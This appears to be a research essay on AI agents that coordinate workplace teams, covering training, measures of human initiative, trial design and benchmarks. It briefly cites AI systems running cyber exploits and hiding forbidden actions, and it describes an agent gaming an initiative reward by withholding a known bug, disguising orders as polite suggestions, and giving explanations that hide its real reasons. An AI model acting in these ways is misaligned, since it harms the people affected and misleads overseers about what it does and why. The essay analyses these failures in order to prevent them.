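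Other evidence is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that the company increasingly needs to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured those ten failures well, and it is harder to score whether an agent is slowly taking over a team's decisions.

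Anthropic's narrowest training carried over poorly, so a developer shouldn't expect deference taught in one workplace to work in another. An agent trained on the payments team's messages might learn to offer three names whenever a card bug appears, but still give nurses flat orders about a ward rota. Even in the same company, it might defer in Slack but become bossy in a video meeting. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest training the agent on many kinds of workplace and including the reasons for deferring, for example that Maya may know something she doesn't want to post. Developers could also copy their advice method by training the agent to advise human managers on when to give an order, then testing whether it coordinates better itself. The test should use workplaces absent from the training.

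### Deferential words with the effect of an order

An agent can learn to sound deferential without giving people any more freedom. "Would you be open to taking this, Maya?" will please most raters and AI judges, because they see only the message, not what happens if Maya says no. Training that rewards tone would therefore encourage the agent to phrase orders as suggestions, since this gets the work done and earns good ratings.

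Developers could instead simulate colleagues who decline, and score what the agent does next. The agent should lose reward if it asks for an explanation, repeats the request or reports the refusal to a manager, and keep the reward if it offers the bug to someone else. Developers would also need to simulate colleagues who agree reluctantly, because real people often do. Reading the agent's account of why it sent a message isn't a sufficient check. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a polite explanation might leave out the real cause.

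### Rewarding initiative itself

A developer could try to reward initiative directly by running an agent in many teams and crediting it with each useful project that somebody starts without being asked. This reward would be very sparse. If 20 teams each started five such projects in six months, the agent would be rewarded only 100 times. An agent that posts five messages per team per working day, about as many as Google's Team Agent, would send some 12,500 messages over the same period, and the developer would have to work out which of them had encouraged or discouraged a project. Simulated teams would be cheaper, but they would help only if the simulated engineers lost and regained initiative as real ones do, and nobody knows how to model that yet.

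The agent could also learn to earn this reward dishonestly, by withholding information. If it finds a fault in the card module on Monday and says nothing, Maya may discover the fault on Wednesday and start fixing it unasked. The agent would then be rewarded for her initiative, even though its silence left customers unable to pay for two days. The reward would therefore need a penalty for withholding useful information, which increases with the harm caused by the delay.

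## How to measure whether a deployed coordinator preserves initiative

No training method guarantees that a coordinator will preserve people's initiative, so a company has to check after deployment. Most companies already know how many suggestions people accept, how satisfied they are, and how many messages and tickets they produce. These figures can all look good while people start less and less work on their own.

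### Why the easy measures mislead

A high acceptance rate can mean that the agent's suggestions are good or that nobody is reading them. Suppose 90 of 100 suggestions are correct. A careful team accepts those 90 and rejects the rest, while an inattentive team accepts all 100 and scores higher. If an update raises the number of correct suggestions to 99, the careful team accepts 99%, and the rate hardly distinguishes the two teams.

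Comparing how often a team accepts the agent's work at low and high stakes helps show whether people are still checking it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. People used its output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. A team that approves changes to customers' card data as readily as it approves refunds has probably stopped checking, unless the agent is much better at handling card data.

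User satisfaction can mislead too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations that could give people false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often users' statements of regret, that people had acted against their values. An engineer who gradually stops looking for flaws never has such a moment of regret, so satisfaction ratings can miss the change.

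Counting activity is no better a measure of initiative. *GCAgent* (2026) reports that its system of AI agents for group chats raised message volume by 28.8% over 350 days. A coordinator could also raise message volume by asking everyone for an update each morning. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to write advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an AI partner sent 62% more messages but made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Whether they seem more active depends on which count is used, and neither count shows who had the ideas.

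### Four measures from the logs

A team's tickets and messages can supply four better measures, though each has a loophole.

| Measure | Formula | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-started share | Lasting tasks that people started unprompted ÷ all tasks started | Split one idea into ten tickets, or have the agent prompt people privately |
| Override rate and success | Overrides ÷ all assignments and suggestions; overrides that proved right ÷ overrides reviewed | Have the agent include obviously bad assignments for people to reject |
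| Spread of desirable work | Lowest share of desirable work in the team ÷ average share | Relabel dull work as desirable |
| Delay in human replies | Median wait for a person's reply when the agent answers at once − median wait when it holds back | Post "looking into it" and do nothing |

A task is unprompted if nobody, including the agent, assigned, suggested or mentioned it beforehand. Initiative also requires persistence, so the measure counts only unprompted tasks that people finish or are still working on after four weeks. Suppose a team of eight starts 60 tasks in March, 12 of which meet both conditions. Its self-started share is 12 ÷ 60 = 20%. If the agent adds 40 extra routine tasks in April and people otherwise do what they did in March, the share falls to 12 ÷ 100 = 12%. The team should therefore also report the number of self-started tasks per person, which is still 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5.

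Neither figure shows whether one person starts everything. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which tests AI agents with simulated colleagues, measures this with Initiative Entropy. The usual entropy formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each member's share of everything the team started. For a team of eight engineers, dividing the result by the logarithm of the team's size gives 1 when they all start the same number of tasks, and log 2 ÷ log 8 = 0.33 when two of them each start half the tasks.

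The entropy measures only how evenly initiative is spread, so a team where everyone starts one task a year also scores 1. A company should leave the agent out of the calculation. Otherwise, if one person used to start every task and the agent takes over half of them, the entropy rises even though people are starting fewer tasks.

Override rates need a check of the assignments people accepted, because the rate alone doesn't show how many of the agent's mistakes they missed. Suppose the agent makes 200 assignments in a month and people override 20 (10%). An engineer from another team reviews those 20 without knowing which choice was the agent's, and prefers the person's choice in 15 (75%). The reviewer then checks a random 30 of the 180 accepted assignments and finds three mistakes, which implies about 18 among all 180. People therefore caught 15 of roughly 33 mistakes, or about 45%. These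 estimates depend on the reviewer's judgment, which can be wrong.

A low override rate shouldn't be a target, because disagreement is often useful. When users in Shao and colleagues' data ran into a problem and challenged the AI's reasoning, an AI classifier judged the result productive in 81.5% of those conversations.

To measure how evenly desirable work is spread, the company has to ask people privately what they like, and ask again every few months. If desirable tasks take up 60% of Maya's time, 40% of Tom's and 20% of Ines's, the score is the lowest share divided by the average, or 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. An even spread scores 1, but so does a team where everyone gets only 5%, so the average matters too. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of agents that plan group trips, similarly balances how well a plan suits the group overall with how fair it is.

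A company can measure how long colleagues take to reply to a request to see whether they go quiet once the agent has answered, as people did in one of Google's teams. For requests that aren't urgent, the agent should withhold its answer on a random half, so that the company can compare reply times with and without it. The choice should be random because the agent may otherwise answer mainly the easy requests, which would make the comparison unfair. Silence from colleagues is harmless if the agent's answer was enough, so a reviewer should rate all its answers, including the withheld ones, and the company should compare only requests whose answers were rated inadequate.

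The median wait has to include requests that no person answers. If people answer three of five requests after 5, 10 and 20 minutes and ignore the other two, the median wait is 20 minutes. Dropping the two ignored requests would cut it to 10 and make the team look faster.

### Planting errors and removing the agent

A company can plant wrong assignments and record who notices, because logs can't show how people would respond to a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. Each planted error should be easy for an attentive person to spot and do no damage if everyone misses it. For example, the agent could assign Tom a ticket that Ines closed yesterday. Refunds and real card data are too risky to use. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the errors and cancel each one before it wastes more than a few minutes.

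The company also has to ask people afterwards what they noticed. Tom may have seen that the ticket was closed and said nothing because he didn't want to argue with the agent. The company could address that by making it easier to refuse an assignment, whereas inattention calls for a different remedy.

A team that catches six of ten planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the test is better for comparing large groups of teams than for judging one team. Engineers who know about the test will probably check more carefully than usual, and some may dismiss a real mistake as a planted one.

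The second test is to switch the agent off and see whether the team still plans well. Switching it off for a day tests something different from switching it off for several weeks, as in the colonoscopy studies. In either case, the company can record how many tasks have an owner by the end of the first day and how often people have to wait for each other.

It can also give the team a planning exercise with a known best answer, and divide the shortest possible finishing time by the team's. The three engineers' nine-hour plan for the card bug, which could have taken five hours, would score 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56, though the exercise should be harder than that one. Teams need to do a similar exercise before they start working with the agent, or a low score could just mean they were never good at planning.

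A team that works without the agent for one week each quarter loses about 8% of its benefit. If the agent saves each engineer an hour a week, a team of eight loses eight hours a quarter. The agent can keep running in the background during that week and step in if payments fail.

People should know about both tests before they agree to them. The company can tell them that a few assignments in the next six months will be deliberately wrong, without saying which, and explain each one afterwards. Google's trial of Team Agent offers some useful precedents. Qadri and colleagues report that teams could remove the agent at any time and limit its private messages to people who had agreed to receive them.

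Requiring everyone's consent makes recruitment harder. If each engineer has a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all eight will agree in only about 66% of teams (0.95⁸). The teams that agree may be keener on AI than most. Engineers may also find it hard to refuse a manager, so they should give their answer to someone outside their reporting line, who tells the manager only whether the team is taking part.

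### A trial with 40 teams

Suppose a company recruits 40 teams of eight. The agent assigns work in 20 randomly chosen teams and suggests work in the other 20. It has the same information and makes the same proposals in both groups. The only difference is that people have to give a reason for declining assigned work. After six months, the company compares how many lasting tasks people in each group started unprompted.

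The trial has 320 participants, but they don't provide as much information as 320 unrelated people would. Teammates share a manager, a codebase and habits, so they tend to resemble each other. The intra-team correlation measures this resemblance. At 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers. At 1, everyone in a team scores the same, so eight people tell the company no more than one would. With teams of *m* people and a correlation of *ρ*, the loss of information is

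design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7

if the correlation is 0.1. The 320 people therefore count as about 320 ÷ 1.7 = 188, or 94 in each group. If the correlation were 0.3, they would count as only 103.

With 94 in each group, the smallest difference the trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold is about 2.8 × √(2/94) = 0.41 standard deviations. That is fairly large compared with the drop in voluntary ideas in the water slogan experiment, which was only about 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 1,000 teams. If the 40-team trial found no difference, a modest loss of initiative would still be quite possible.

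Recruiting more teams helps more than recruiting larger ones. In 80 teams of eight, 640 people would count as about 376 independent people, compared with 256 in 40 teams of 16. Measuring initiative before the trial also helps. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.41 to about 0.29.

Randomising individuals within a team would fail because each person's treatment affects their teammates. Suppose the agent assigns work to Maya but only suggests it to Tom. Once the agent assigns the card bug to Maya, Tom can't choose it, and he may become more cautious after watching her explain why she declined a ticket.

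Comparing teammates can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose orders lead Maya to start one fewer task, and Tom notices the gap and starts one more. The difference between them grows by two, but the team starts as many tasks as before. Randomising whole teams avoids this as long as the teams don't share much work.

The company should choose one main measure in advance. If it tests six unrelated measures at the 5% significance level and the agent has no effect on any of them, there is a 26% chance that at least one will appear significant (1 − 0.95⁶). The company should also report how many people leave each group, since departures can distort the averages.

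Updates to the agent have to reach both groups at the same time. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of teams with an AI teammate, loosened the agent's role in both conditions after the first session. A company running a six-month trial will probably have to make several such updates.

The trial can't show whether either group would have done better with an agent that waits to be asked. Testing this would require a third group, ideally another 20 teams.

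### What existing instruments measure

Researchers have built several instruments to measure how much control people keep when they use AI, but none measures whether people on a team continue to initiate work.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support human agency, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' unusual values. Anthropic's models did best at leaving decisions to users, averaging 59.5% compared with 17.8% for xAI's, but worst at respecting unusual values.

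Scores also changed sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on keeping appropriate social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. This is another reason to retest a coordinator after every update.

Each test is one message from one user. If Tom asks who should take the card bug, an agent that asks him a good question and leaves the decision to him could get full marks, even though Maya had no say. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores. Their human raters often disagreed about which replies supported agency.

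Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

That low figure should give a software team little reassurance. Under their definition, losing a skill counts as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. An engineer who forgets how to plan a week's work might not count either. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen someone gradually give up initiative over several months.

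The Human Agency Scale measures how much human involvement a task needs, from H1, where the AI does the task alone, to H5, where the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to rate their own tasks, 844 in total. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often preferred H3, an equal partnership.

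The experts rated most of computer programmers' tasks H1 but most of IT project managers' tasks H4, meaning the AI needs human input to succeed. This suggests they considered coordinating work harder to automate than writing code. But they gave those ratings in early 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

The scale records what people want for each task, not what they do. It also treats the human side as one person. If Tom directs the agent closely while it reorganises Maya's week, the work could be H4 for him and H1 for her.

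Shao and colleagues applied the scale to their 249,834 conversations and found that the human led in 72% and the AI did all or most of the work in 18%. But they studied a chatbot, which waits for a person to start each conversation, and left out Anthropic's agent products, so the result is weak evidence about agents that start conversations themselves. The labels may also be inaccurate, because the researchers refined the instructions for each one only until an AI model's labels matched their own on ten sample conversations.

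Benchmarks for agents with several users are newer and mostly measure competence. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on conflicting instructions, access to confidential data and scheduling meetings with simulated colleagues. The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Conflict between users made most models less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't.

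When instructions conflict, the benchmark rewards the agent for following the more senior person. An agent could therefore score perfectly while passing on every order from senior people and ignoring everyone else. Yang and colleagues say that this hierarchy is a test setting, not a recommendation, and that people should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

Other benchmarks cover parts of a coordinator's job. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember who said what in a group conversation. In *GroupTravelBench*, fewer than 12% of any model's trip plans were valid. ProACT, which decides when a team needs an interruption, includes instructions to preserve human agency, but Yang and colleagues score its messages on whether they are appropriate, disruptive, concise and useful.

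The chat-timing experiment comes closer to what teams need, because Wang and colleagues asked the people in each conversation when they would have wanted a message. Everyone in the group chose the same moment for only 30% of the messages, and people usually kept their choice after seeing what the others chose. A benchmark with a single correct answer would have hidden that disagreement. But each group met only once, so the experiment couldn't show how an agent affects people over time.

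*Out of sync* followed teams over several weeks and combined their chat logs with surveys about how much they depended on the AI and how unequal their conversations were, though neither directly measures initiative. A company could combine logs and surveys in a similar way, and also track the share of work people start themselves and include a period without the agent.

### Measuring initiative without suppressing it

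To find out whether an engineer started something unprompted, a company has to know what others said to that engineer beforehand. Collecting this information can itself discourage initiative. Maya might try an odd idea for the card module if nobody is counting, but stick to safe projects if abandoning a project lowers her score. Some Google employees had already moved conversations away from an agent that could read them.

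Ju and Aral's experimental platform recorded every keystroke, edit and scroll. That may be acceptable in an experiment people join for one task, but it would be oppressive in a permanent job. Surveys don't entirely avoid the problem. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may hide their real views if they worry about surveillance or losing their job.

A less intrusive method is to ask whoever opens a ticket to tick a box saying whether the idea was their own, a colleague's or the agent's. People will sometimes misremember or overstate their own role, but nobody has to read their messages. The company can also collect data for one week a month instead of continuously, and delete individual records once it has calculated the team's total.

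To test whether measurement suppresses initiative, the company could turn on detailed logging for a random half of the teams in each group and ask all 40 teams to submit proposals for new work at the end of the trial. If the logged teams submitted noticeably fewer proposals, that would suggest the logging was suppressing initiative.

Reporting only team totals gives people some protection. The study of 249,834 conversations offers a model, since Anthropic gave the researchers descriptions and statistics for groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves. But in a team of eight, people may still be able to work out individual figures. If a team starts 24 tasks in May and 15 in June, when only Maya is away, her manager may conclude that she starts about nine a month. Combining quarterly totals across several teams would make such guesses much harder.

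A team's total can also hold steady when Ines no longer starts anything and Tom makes up for it. The entropy measure would show that initiative had become concentrated without naming anyone, and the team could then discuss why among themselves.

Each team should see its own results first and decide whether to share them with its manager. Senior managers need only averages across many teams to decide whether to keep the agent. Nobody should use the figures for pay, promotion or dismissal. If a bonus depended on the self-started share, engineers would soon open trivial tickets to raise it.

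The coordinator shouldn't have access to the results either. If it did, and Maya had started nothing this month, it might encourage her to show initiative, and whatever she did next would no longer be unprompted.
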